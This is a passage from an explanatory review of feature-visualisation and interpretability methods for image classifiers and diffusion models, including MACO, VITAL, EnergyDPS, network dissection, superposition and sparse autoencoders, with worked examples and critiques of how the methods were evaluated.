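Fel and colleagues generated images for 500 classes of a ResNet and tested them on six other classifiers. The classifiers assigned 82% to 97% of the MACO images to the intended class, compared with 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. For a vision transformer, the ranges were 48% to 84% and 25% to 62%. In an experiment with 174 people, MACO images also helped participants predict a network's responses, while Fourier images gave no significant benefit.

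More readable images did not activate the network more strongly. On FlexiViT, another vision transformer, MACO reached an average logit of about 5. Without the crops and noise, it reached 11.7, but the images were less like real photographs. Fel and colleagues add that a visualisation may have to depart from the spectrum of photographs to reveal some things about the network, such as reliance on an irrelevant cue. But the prior is weak. Average magnitudes contain no ears or wheels, so an ear in a MACO image almost certainly came from the network.

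### Generator networks and DeepInversion

An older approach uses a second network to draw the image. In DGN-AM, which Nguyen and colleagues describe in their survey, the first layers of CaffeNet (a version of the early classifier AlexNet) turn a photograph into a code of 4,096 numbers. A generator G learns to reconstruct the photograph from this code. During its training, another network tries to tell G's output from real photographs, which pushes G towards realistic images. To visualise a unit, the program leaves G unchanged and searches for a code h:

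h ← h + ε₁ ∂a(G(h))/∂h − ε₂ ∂R(h)/∂h,

where R penalises extreme codes and ε₁ and ε₂ are step sizes. Changing one number in the code changes many pixels together, so the search tends to produce whole objects with natural colours. The images had limited variety, however, and resembled the nine photographs that activated the unit most. A successor, PPGN, added noise at each step and a learned model of realistic codes, which made them more varied.

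DeepInversion (2020) uses the mean and variance that each channel had during training, which many convolutional networks store in their batch normalisation layers. It therefore needs neither a generator nor photographs. DeepInversion raises the score of a class and penalises a batch of generated images if the batch's channel means and variances depart from the stored ones. Standard vision transformers do not store these statistics.

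The method depends heavily on batch size. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tested it on ResNet-50 and used CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, to classify the generated images. CLIP identified the correct class for 29.9% of the images generated in batches of 64, but for only 4.7% of those generated one at a time, probably because a single image gives a poor estimate of a mean and variance over the whole training set.

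### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

VITAL searches for an image whose activations in several layers are distributed like those of a set of real reference images, rather than one that maximises the activation. Görgün and colleagues found that activations don't follow a bell curve or any other standard shape, so they compare the full set of values in each channel instead of its mean and variance.

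The method uses a sort-matching loss. Suppose a channel has only four positions, with activations of 0, 3, 0 and 1 in one reference image and 1, 0, 5 and 0 in another. Sorting each set gives 0, 0, 1, 3 and 0, 0, 1, 5, and averaging them rank by rank gives 0, 0, 1, 4. The program assigns these values as targets to the positions of the generated image by rank, so the position with the highest activation gets the 4, the next highest gets the 1, and the other two get 0.

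| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation in the generated image | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Target | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The loss is the mean squared difference, (1 + 0 + 1 + 9)/4 = 2.75. Most of it comes from position 4, where the channel has a second strong response but the reference images have only one. If the channel detects eyes, minimising the loss removes the extra eye. Activation maximisation would have kept it, since a second eye raises the channel's average. However, the loss does not depend on where in the image a response occurs, which may be why VITAL has trouble with complicated spatial arrangements. Görgün and colleagues show an ambulance and a Persian cat with unrealistic structures.

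The reference images for a class are 50 random training images of that class. For a hidden unit, the program cuts the training images into patches and takes those that activate the unit most, at most one from each image. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the reference set of a ResNet-50 class, the share of generated images that CLIP recognised fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, although ResNet-50 itself still assigned 99.9% of the generated images to the intended class. So the reference images influence the content of the picture, and the network's own accuracy does not show when they are wrong.

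Reference patches can also contain things unrelated to the unit. A unit that detects animals' ears will often be active in pictures with grass, and plain matching would copy the grass too. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before sorting. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that starts at the unit and passes its activation backwards, dividing it among the neurons that contributed. Grass detectors get low relevance scores for the ear unit, so grass is less prominent in the visualisation.

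Görgün and colleagues left this weighting out of their main results for classes. With the weighting, the image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, showed little more than the cap. That image is probably closer to what the network uses, but people find a whole mushroom easier to recognise.

The table shows their results for ResNet-50 and for ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. "Own accuracy" is the share of images that the visualised network assigns to the intended class. FID is the distance between the features of generated and real images in that network, so values for different networks are not comparable. Lower FID is better.

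| Network | Method | Own accuracy | Recognised by CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| | MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| | DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| | VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| | Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |
| ViT-L-16 | Fourier | 25.3% | 1.7% | 991 |
| | MACO | 44.3% | 3.9% | 947 |
| | VITAL | 99.8% | 68.2% | 126 |
| | Real photographs | – | 64.8% | – |

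MACO can have low accuracy because raising one logit can raise others too, as with the hartebeest and the impala. ResNet-50 labelled MACO's "Maltese dog" image a silky terrier, with "coral reef" second. MACO's scores also depend on its settings. Its accuracy on ResNet-50 fell to 2.1% at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, even though Görgün and colleagues found these larger images easier to read.

VITAL's low FID is weak evidence for the method. FID compares the features of generated and real images, and VITAL's loss makes those features similar, so the method partly optimises for what FID measures. The CLIP score is more independent because the optimisation doesn't use CLIP, but the content that CLIP recognises may come from the reference images. For ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised VITAL's images slightly more often than real photographs, so the score can't reflect realism alone.

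Görgün and colleagues also ran a study with 58 volunteers, who did three things:

- They rated from 1 to 5 how well images for ten classes fitted the class name.
- They rated how well images for hidden units matched the real patches that activate those units most.
- They described images in their own words, without being told the class.

VITAL received many more scores of 4 and 5 than the other methods. For the free descriptions, a language model measured how close each answer was to the true class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than MACO's or DeepInversion's, and the bottom 5% of its images scored around 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

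The free descriptions are the most convincing part because nobody had told the participants what to look for. The ratings for hidden units favour VITAL because it constructs its images to match top-activating patches. In the tasks about classes, an ordinary photograph of a zebra would have done very well without revealing anything about the network. The study shows that people can recognise what VITAL's images depict, but not whether the images describe the network correctly.

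### Steering an image generator with text

Diffusion models, the technology behind many text-to-image programs, start from random noise and remove it step by step until a realistic picture remains. A text prompt steers the process. In *Diffexplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) search for the prompt whose pictures most strongly activate a unit. Their "soft" prompt is a list of vectors that need not correspond to any words, so gradient ascent can adjust it. They use a diffusion model with fewer than ten steps, which makes it practical to backpropagate through the whole process. They also draw new noise at each step of the search so that the prompt doesn't depend on one starting point.

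The images generated for the class "bee" in CaffeNet showed flowers without bees, and those for "dog sled" showed dogs, snow and trees. Pennisi and colleagues asked 100 students to rate how closely generated images resembled the highlighted parts of photographs, on a scale from 1 to 5. DiffExplainer scored 3.08, compared with 2.40 for a method that optimises pixels. However, the search is unstable and produces unclear images when it begins from an unlucky starting point.

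*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses real words instead. A language model, BERT, fills the gaps in a sentence such as "a picture of a ___", and the program adjusts a soft prompt in front of the sentence to change which words BERT chooses. The diffusion model Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence, and the classifier scores it. The gradient was too weak after passing back through all these stages, so the program also records the words that have worked best so far and trains the soft prompt to predict them. Finally, another model captions 50 of the images and writes a report on what the classifier seems to rely on.

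A report in plain English is convenient, and prompts work well for classes because classes have names. Units inside a network often have no name, and a unit may respond to a particular curve or mesh that no short phrase describes. The diffusion model can draw only what a prompt can produce. Soft prompts are less restricted than words, but they still act through the part of the diffusion model that takes in text.

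### EnergyDPS: an explanation as a distribution

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (May 2026) proposes explaining a unit with a distribution of images, q(x), rather than a single image, because the image that activates a unit most may be quite untypical of what activates it. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images and s(x) the unit's activation. Images from q(x) have a higher average s(x) than natural images do, but q(x) otherwise differs from p(x) as little as possible.

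The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)), which is zero when q and p are the same. The problem is to minimise it while the average activation under q is at least m and the probabilities add up to one. With the multipliers β and λ for these two conditions, the function to minimise is

Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) − β(Σ q(x)s(x) − m) − λ(Σ q(x) − 1).

Setting its derivative with respect to q(x) to zero gives log(q(x)/p(x)) + 1 − βs(x) − λ = 0. Solved for q(x), this is

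q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A higher target m requires a higher β.

Suppose natural images fall into three types for a given unit. Unrelated scenes make up 0.90 of the images and produce an activation of 0, tennis courts make up 0.09 and produce 2, and close-ups of tennis balls make up 0.01 and produce 5. At β = 1, the three weights are 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, 0.09 × e² = 0.67 and 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, 3.05, gives the shares in the third row.

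| β | Unrelated scenes | Tennis courts | Tennis balls | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 4.91 |

Activation maximisation returns only the tennis ball, the rarest type. Taking all images above a threshold is unstable. With a threshold of 1.9, nine out of ten selected images are courts, but at 2.1 all of them are balls. The weighted distribution changes smoothly and, at moderate values of β, contains both courts and balls. The paper reports a real unit much like this one, with court-like surfaces at low activations and a tennis ball at high ones. The formula doesn't determine the right β, though, and at β = 1 almost a third of the images are unrelated to the unit.

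Nobody can list all natural images, so a diffusion model trained on ImageNet stands in for p. EnergyDPS, the paper's sampling method, works as follows:

1. Start from an image of pure noise.
2. Let the diffusion model predict the clean image hidden in the current noisy one.
3. Combine the two and add a little fresh noise, which gives a slightly less noisy image.
4. Run the network on the predicted clean image, compute the gradient of s with respect to the noisy image, and move the image along it by an amount proportional to β.
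5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

Different starting noise gives different samples. In 2019, Nguyen and colleagues described activation maximisation similarly, as a walk combining a step to increase the unit's activation, a step towards realistic images and some random noise. EnergyDPS applies this approach to any differentiable unit without further training. The samples follow q only approximately, because step 4 uses a substitute for the exact correction at each noise level, which is unknown, and because the program switches off the guidance once the activation passes a set limit.

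The formula also gives a lower bound on what a text prompt costs. If q* is the ideal distribution for a target m, then any distribution q that reaches the same target satisfies

KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q*‖p) + KL(q‖q*).

If no prompt produces images distributed like q*, even the best prompt's image distribution is further from natural images than necessary, by at least its distance from q*.

The main test used 100 random features that a variant of the sparse autoencoder extracted from DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels. For each feature, the experimenters tuned EnergyDPS, DiffExplainer and a method they call MACO to produce images that activated the feature about as strongly as the top four dataset images did. They then showed grids of four images to four people and two AI models, without telling them which method had made the images. The raters described what the images had in common and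 rated its clarity from 1 to 4.

| Method | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

A score of 3 meant that the shared concept was reasonably visible, so EnergyDPS did well. The comparison with MACO is less solid than it looks. The paper's appendix describes its MACO as direct pixel optimisation, which is not the phase-only method of Fel and colleagues. The four raters also disagreed widely. One gave MACO 2.77 and EnergyDPS 2.90, while another gave them 1.02 and 3.57. A plain average of the individual scores in the appendix is 2.02 for MACO and 2.88 for EnergyDPS, slightly different from the published figures. The test was also run at the activation of the strongest dataset examples, so it provides little evidence about the milder distributions that motivated the method.

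DiffExplainer reached similar activations, but its images often showed something quite different from the dataset examples. DEXTER did worse on the one feature reported, a wing-like pattern, reaching an activation of 1.4 compared with about 15 for the other methods. One would expect this if a few words can't describe the feature. EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image, twice as long as the MACO baseline and less than half as long as DiffExplainer.

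### Separating the network's contribution from the prior's

The central trade-off is that a stronger prior makes an image easier to read but makes it harder to tell whether its content comes from the network or the prior. If an image made with a generator or diffusion model shows a dog with two well-placed ears, the network may have learned how dogs' ears are arranged, or the image model may have supplied the arrangement, and the image alone doesn't show which.

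Generating images without any optimisation gives one estimate of the prior's share. Carnemolla and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion only the name of a class and counted how many of 100 images the classifier assigned to that class. For classes where the classifier relies on the object itself, the score was 86.4 with the name alone and 87.9 with DEXTER's optimised prompt, so optimisation added almost nothing. For classes where it relies on incidental cues such as the background, optimisation raised the score from 43.1 to 63.0. A clear picture of the named object is therefore weak evidence about a classifier, and a prompt that departs from the class name is more informative.

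Another check is to change the prior. A feature of the picture that survives the change is more likely to come from the network. In the EnergyDPS experiments, an automatic score for image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48 when the ImageNet diffusion model was replaced with one trained only on faces. The EnergyDPS paper concludes that the images should be read relative to the chosen prior.

Researchers can also test a method by training a network on data with a known quirk and checking whether the method reveals it. Pennisi and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate age from faces, using data in which each age group came from a single ethnic group, and DiffExplainer's images showed the link between age and ethnicity. Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet on photographs with swapped colour channels. The images from DGN-AM had the swapped colours even though its generator had learned from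 normal photographs, so a strong prior doesn't always override what the network has learned.

A generator trained on real images can still hide what a classifier relies on. For the "bee" class, DGN-AM produced bees where DiffExplainer produced flowers. Pennisi and colleagues take this as a sign that DGN-AM's generator concealed the classifier's reliance on flowers, because it can produce only what resembles its training images. DiffExplainer's flowers also came from an image model, so this reliance is still a hypothesis. Showing the classifier photographs of flowers without bees would test it directly. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar test on a network that writes captions. When they generated images for the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", they got branches without birds. They then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still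 mentioned one.

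## Choosing what to visualise: neurons, directions and sparse features

A good optimiser and a good prior help little when the chosen unit has no single meaning. The best-known example is unit 55 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e, whose images showed cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The generated images contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the unit detects a subtle feature common to cats and cars. Wang and Ponce, by contrast, think shared local shapes explain many odd responses in the macaque brain.

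Such polysemantic neurons make a network much harder to understand. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately. Visualising these neurons can also produce misleading pictures. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* reports that, for one neuron in a late layer, optimisation produced the same mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub from every starting point.

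### Three features in two neurons

Feature visualisation can target directions as well as individual neurons. The activations of a layer's n neurons at one position define a point in an n-dimensional "activation space", with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons, and its activation is the weighted sum of theirs. In *Feature Visualization*, for instance, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a picture of a black and white mosaic.

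According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). For example, two neurons can represent three features if a cat adds (0.5, 0.87) to their activations, a car adds (0.5, −0.87) and a ball adds (−1, 0), which puts the three directions 120 degrees apart. Activations can be negative here, as in the toy networks. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the matching components of the feature's direction, adds the products and sets negative totals to zero.

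| In the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Totals for cat, car, ball | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Ball | −1 | 0 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The next layer recovers a feature perfectly when only one is present. When a cat and a car appear together, each comes out at half strength. This matters less when features are rare. If each appears independently in 1% of images, only about 1% of the images with any feature contain more than one. If each appears in 30% of images, the share is a third.

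Trained networks found similar solutions. Elhage and colleagues gave a network two neurons for five features of different importance. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so each one produces a false reading of 0.31 for the next. This false reading is called interference, and its size is the inner product of the two directions. Positive interference does more harm than negative, as *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) also notes. The cut-off removes negative readings automatically, but the network has to subtract a constant to remove positive ones.

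The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so larger layers have room for far more of them. But Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

The example also shows that visualising a single neuron can mix several features. Neuron 1 outputs half the cat feature plus half the car feature minus the ball feature, so the image that maximises it contains both a cat and a car. Using the same optimiser to maximise the direction (0.5, 0.87) instead produces only a cat, because this direction discourages cars and balls. In a real network, nobody knows the right directions in advance.

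### Are neurons better targets than random directions?

If features lie in arbitrary directions, there is no reason to expect a neuron to be more meaningful than a random combination of neurons. Christian Szegedy and other researchers reported that the images that most activated random directions seemed as meaningful as those that most activated individual neurons. But they judged this by looking at the images, and people can often find something in common among a handful of pictures.

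Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a score. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which labels mark the pixels belonging to each of more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. Their method gives a convolutional channel a name as follows:

1. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
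2. Enlarge the channel's activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are either marked or labelled, counted over the whole dataset. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
4. Name the channel after the concept with the highest IoU, and call it a detector if the score is above 0.04.

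The cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks, because high scores are often impossible. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and the channel is above its threshold at 0.5% of them, the channel can't score much above 0.1 even if it is active only inside the concept. The score therefore depends on how much of the images the concept covers as well as on how well the name fits.

To test whether neurons are more interpretable than other directions, Bau and colleagues multiplied the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer by a random rotation matrix. Each new unit is a random mixture of all the old ones. The layer loses no information, since the next layer could undo the rotation. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. In a longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), single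 channels also matched most of the concepts shown better than the best rotated units did. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons.

The rotation experiment is the strongest of these results because it keeps the measure fixed and changes only the axes. Elhage and colleagues suggest that features tend to line up with the neurons' axes because the network sets negative values to zero separately for each neuron, although superposition works against this alignment. However, a random direction mixes hundreds of neurons, so it is a weak baseline. The experiment shows that neurons are better than random directions, but it leaves open whether well-chosen directions are better still.

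Directions may not be the right units either. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling up a layer's activations, without changing their direction, can switch neurons in later layers on or off. Two activation vectors with the same direction can therefore have different effects.

### Names and logical formulas

The names from network dissection are only as good as the list of concepts. For one unit that the method called "crosswalk", a person had written "horizontal lines". Bau and colleagues also asked human raters whether the names described the image patches that most activated each unit. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns. (These percentages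 cover only units that people could interpret in the first place.)

A single name also can't describe a unit with several meanings, so Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, search for logical formulas that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They use beam search, which starts with individual concepts and keeps the ten best. It then repeatedly combines each of these with further concepts and keeps the ten best formulas, up to a maximum length.

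Mu and Andreas's main example is unit 483 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) trained to recognise scenes. They give an IoU of 0.08 for "river", 0.14 for "water", 0.15 for "water OR river" and 0.16 for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". On its own, "NOT blue" scores only 0.004, since it covers most of every image. The pixel counts below, which assume the unit is active on 1,000 pixels, show why "NOT blue" helps in the formula. They are invented but reproduce the published scores.

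| Formula | Active pixels covered | Other pixels covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 420 | 2,000 | 420/3,000 = 0.14 |
| water OR river | 480 | 2,200 | 480/3,200 = 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 464 | 1,900 | 464/2,900 = 0.16 |

Adding "river" covers some active pixels that "water" missed. Excluding blue loses 16 active pixels but removes 300 where the unit is inactive, so the score rises. The formula suggests that the unit responds more to water that isn't blue, which the label "water" would not have shown. The improvement is small, though, and another figure in the paper gives the same formula a score of only 0.13.

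Unit 106 is a more convincing case. Network dissection labels it "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, including pitch, tennis court and baseball field but excluding football field, scores 0.17, so the unit seems to detect sports fields in general. Across the layer, the average score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. Some increase is expected because a longer formula has more ways to fit the data.

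Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand and judged 31% of them polysemantic. That figure depends partly on human judgement, because a formula alone can't show whether a unit is polysemantic. The images for "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all contain vertical rails, which Broden has no label for, although the concepts seem unrelated. The concepts in "operating room OR castle OR bathroom" seem similarly unrelated, but Mu and Andreas found no common pattern in those images.

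The search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that always finds it, and shows that 10% to 40% of formulas from beam search were not optimal when the concepts overlapped. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) deals with the fixed list of labels by using another model to mark the concepts in the images. Both methods improve the description of a neuron, but if the neuron mixes unrelated features, a better formula only describes the mixture more accurately.

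### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to find the underlying features without labels. It is a small second network that learns from the activations of the first, whose weights stay fixed. For a convolutional network, its input h is usually a column through the cube of activations, and for a vision transformer it is usually one token. In the notation of Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, slightly simplified, it consists of two steps:

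z = ReLU(W_enc (h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec z + b

The encoder subtracts a typical activation b from h, multiplies the difference by a matrix, adds a constant for each feature and sets negative values to zero (ReLU). The result z has one number for each sparse feature. The decoder then computes an approximation of h from z. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, expands 768 numbers into 8,192 features.

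Training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = mean (ĥ − h)² + λ mean |z|

The first part penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises active features, with λ setting the balance. The example with two neurons shows why the second part is necessary. Suppose the dictionary contains the correct directions for cat, car and ball, and b is zero. The code z = (1, 0, 0) exactly reproduces the activation for a cat, (0.5, 0.87), but so does (2, 1, 1), because the three directions add up to zero. The reconstruction error is therefore the same for both codes, even though the second also marks car and ball as present. The penalty is lower for the first code, whose numbers add up to 1, than for the second, whose numbers add up to 4.

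In practice the dictionary must also be learned, and the researcher must choose its size and λ. The penalty favours codes with few active features. This is a reasonable guess about how features occur in the world, but the loss has no term for whether the learned features match human concepts. Learned dictionaries also vary between training runs and leave part of the activation unexplained.

Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether standard measures of dictionary quality, such as sparsity and how little the directions overlap, predict how interpretable the features are. For each feature, they gave a language model written descriptions of image patches along with the feature's activations, and asked it to guess the concept. A language model then used this guess to predict the activations on other images. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The researchers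 checked this score in a study with human participants. The standard measures did not correlate with this score or with one another, so a sparse dictionary does not guarantee features that people can understand.

### Activation maximisation for sparse features

To visualise a sparse feature, one adds the encoder to the end of the network and keeps the rest of the loop. The program runs the image up to the chosen layer, passes the activations through the encoder and maximises zₖ, the output for feature k. Where the feature is active, its gradient is

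∂zₖ/∂x = Σᵢ wₖᵢ ∂hᵢ/∂x,

where wₖᵢ is the encoder's weight from neuron i to feature k. The search thus follows a weighted combination of the neurons' gradients, as it would for any other direction. Sparse features are inactive for most images, so the gradient is often zero at the start. One remedy is to maximise the total before negative values become zero, as Erhan and colleagues did for neurons.

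*SALVE* visualised a sparse feature of a ResNet-18 by optimising an image from noise, which developed round shapes and then the dimpled texture of a golf ball. This shows that the procedure works, but gives little evidence about whether sparse features are better than neurons. The features came from the last layer before the logits of a network trained on only ten classes, and most of the strongest ones belonged to a single class, so the picture is close to an ordinary class visualisation.

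Gorton (2024) ran a more informative test in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, training sparse autoencoders on GoogLeNet's early layers. Researchers already knew that some neurons in layer mixed3b detect curves, each at a particular angle, but some angles had no neuron. Gorton found sparse features that filled several of these gaps. She tested these features on artificial curves of known angle and radius, which is better evidence than a generated image alone because it also shows what the features do not respond to.

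Neuron 359 in the same layer responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher λ. The double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This supports her suspicion, but it also means that the features one finds depend on the choice of λ. She describes the work as a very early report that presents examples without a systematic evaluation.

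*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) questions the idea of separate curve detectors. The angle of a curve varies continuously, but neurons and sparse features divide the range of angles into pieces. The paper instead allows a feature to occupy several dimensions, and a single such "block" covered curves at every angle. Because a block does not output a single number, one would have to choose a direction within it to visualise.

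### Raw channels and sparse features in Stable Diffusion

In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) compared raw channels with sparse features. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures in many artistic styles, and an existing sparse autoencoder for one of its later layers. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. The model removes noise over up to 1,000 time steps, and a feature may behave differently at early and late steps.

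Their method, latent visualisation by optimisation, works as follows:

1. Record how often the feature is among the 20 most active ones at each time step, and select up to three peaks.
2. Generate a starting image by "steering": while the model draws a picture, add a multiple of the feature's dictionary direction to the layer's activations.
3. Convert this image to a latent and optimise the latent for 100 steps to raise the feature's activation at the chosen time step. Optionally, add the amount of noise the model expects at that point.
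4. Penalise latent values outside the range that the decoder can handle, and use random transformations as in ordinary feature visualisation.
5. Decode the result into an image.

For a raw channel, the steering and the optimisation use the channel itself. Raw channel 25 produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers, and its dataset examples were dogs, cats and bears. Sparse feature 10331 showed a human figure at two of its three peaks. Feature 9984 is the study's best argument for generating images. It produced coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. Its dataset examples shared no object or texture, only a composition along the same diagonal, which is easy to overlook in the examples alone.

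Without steering, every tested channel and sparse feature produced noise. But a steered starting image already contains whatever the model draws when the feature is turned up, which is a serious complication because some of the final picture's content may come from the starting image. At its third peak, feature 10331 gave a plain image that resembled the starting image. For feature 9984, however, the steered images had no consistent diagonal structure, so the optimisation probably added the diagonal.

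Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute any difference between their pictures of sparse features and raw channels to the autoencoder, but they also used different settings for each. They steered sparse features with a strength of 500 and raw channels with a strength of 50. For raw channels, they used a total variation penalty and smoothed gradients. For sparse features, they used neither, and instead added a penalty that kept the mean and spread of the latent near normal values. They chose the settings that looked best for each kind of unit, so the settings could also explain a difference between the pictures.

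The tuning also relied on visual judgement. Szokalski and Modrzejewski inspected the first 30 channels and the first 30 sparse features, then continued with the six of each that had the most promising starting images. The image for sparse feature 14 first looked like a muddy crowd, but stronger random transformations turned it into cables, which matched the feature's dataset examples. They conclude that the transformations helped the search escape a poor solution. That may be right, but Explainable Intelligent Systems warns about this kind of adjustment.

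The study used only qualitative evaluation, on the grounds that no accepted measure of interpretability exists. Features 9984 and 10331 and one of the two raw channels shown are case studies from outside the first 30, so they don't indicate how often sparse features give clearer pictures. A blind rating like the one for EnergyDPS, with randomly chosen units and the same settings for sparse features and raw channels, would have made the comparison much stronger. The study shows that some sparse features of a diffusion model can produce clear pictures, but it gives only weak evidence that sparse features do so more often than raw channels.

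## Combining visualisation, attribution and grouping

Even a clear picture of a well-chosen unit doesn't show whether the unit mattered for a particular photograph. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposed treating interpretability methods as parts that can be combined to answer such questions. Each display in the article divides a layer into neurons, positions, channels or groups, computes a quantity for each piece, usually its activation or attribution, and shows the result as generated images, heat maps or both. The main example is again the photograph of the puppy and the kitten.

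### Semantic dictionaries and activation grids

At layer mixed4d, each position in the photograph has 528 activations, one per channel. According to the blog post announcing *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, "neuron 538 fired a little bit" means little even to an expert. A semantic dictionary pairs each activation at a position with the generated image for its channel, instead of the channel's number, and sorts the pairs by activation. The list for a position on the puppy may begin with pictures that resemble a floppy ear, a snout and fur.

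Word labels would be quicker to read than images, but they lose detail. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear channels that differ in how long and droopy the ears are and in what surrounds them, and labelling them all "ear" would hide those differences. The article uses generated images, but the same display would work with dataset examples, and with other units such as sparse features.

An activation grid shows one picture per position instead of a list. Each picture is made by treating all the activations at a position as a single direction v and searching for an image whose activations h make h · v large. For mixed4d this gives 14 × 14 = 196 pictures, and sizing each picture according to the length of v shows where the layer responded strongly. Across successive layers, the grids change from edges to textures to recognisable parts of the animals.

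*Activation Grids*, a code notebook published with the article, points out that if the 196 pictures are generated independently, one dog's snout may face left and the next one's right. To avoid this, it builds each picture partly from its own image and partly from images shared among positions with similar activations. The search can still reach any picture, so this changes the coordinates but not the objective, like the Fourier rescaling. But if neighbouring pictures then look alike, it is partly because they share parameters, so the resemblance isn't good evidence that the network represents those positions in the same way.

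### Attribution by position, by channel and between layers

An activation grid shows what a layer responded to, but a strong response may have had no effect on the classification. For a neuron with activation a and the logit of class c, the article's estimate of the effect is

attribution = a × ∂logit_c/∂a.

If the logit is a linear function of the activations, this is exactly how much the logit would fall if the neuron's activation dropped to zero. Otherwise it is an approximation.

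Suppose a layer has three positions and three channels, which respond to floppy ears, shaggy fur and grass. Its activations are (4, 2, 0) at the first two positions and (0, 0, 3) at the third. At every position, the gradients of the "Labrador retriever" logit are 0.5 for ears, −0.25 for shaggy fur (Labradors have short coats) and 0.1 for grass. In GoogLeNet, the gradients are the same at every position only for the final layer, because its activations are then averaged across positions.

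| | Floppy ear | Shaggy fur | Grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 2 × (−0.25) = −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Position 2 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Position 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
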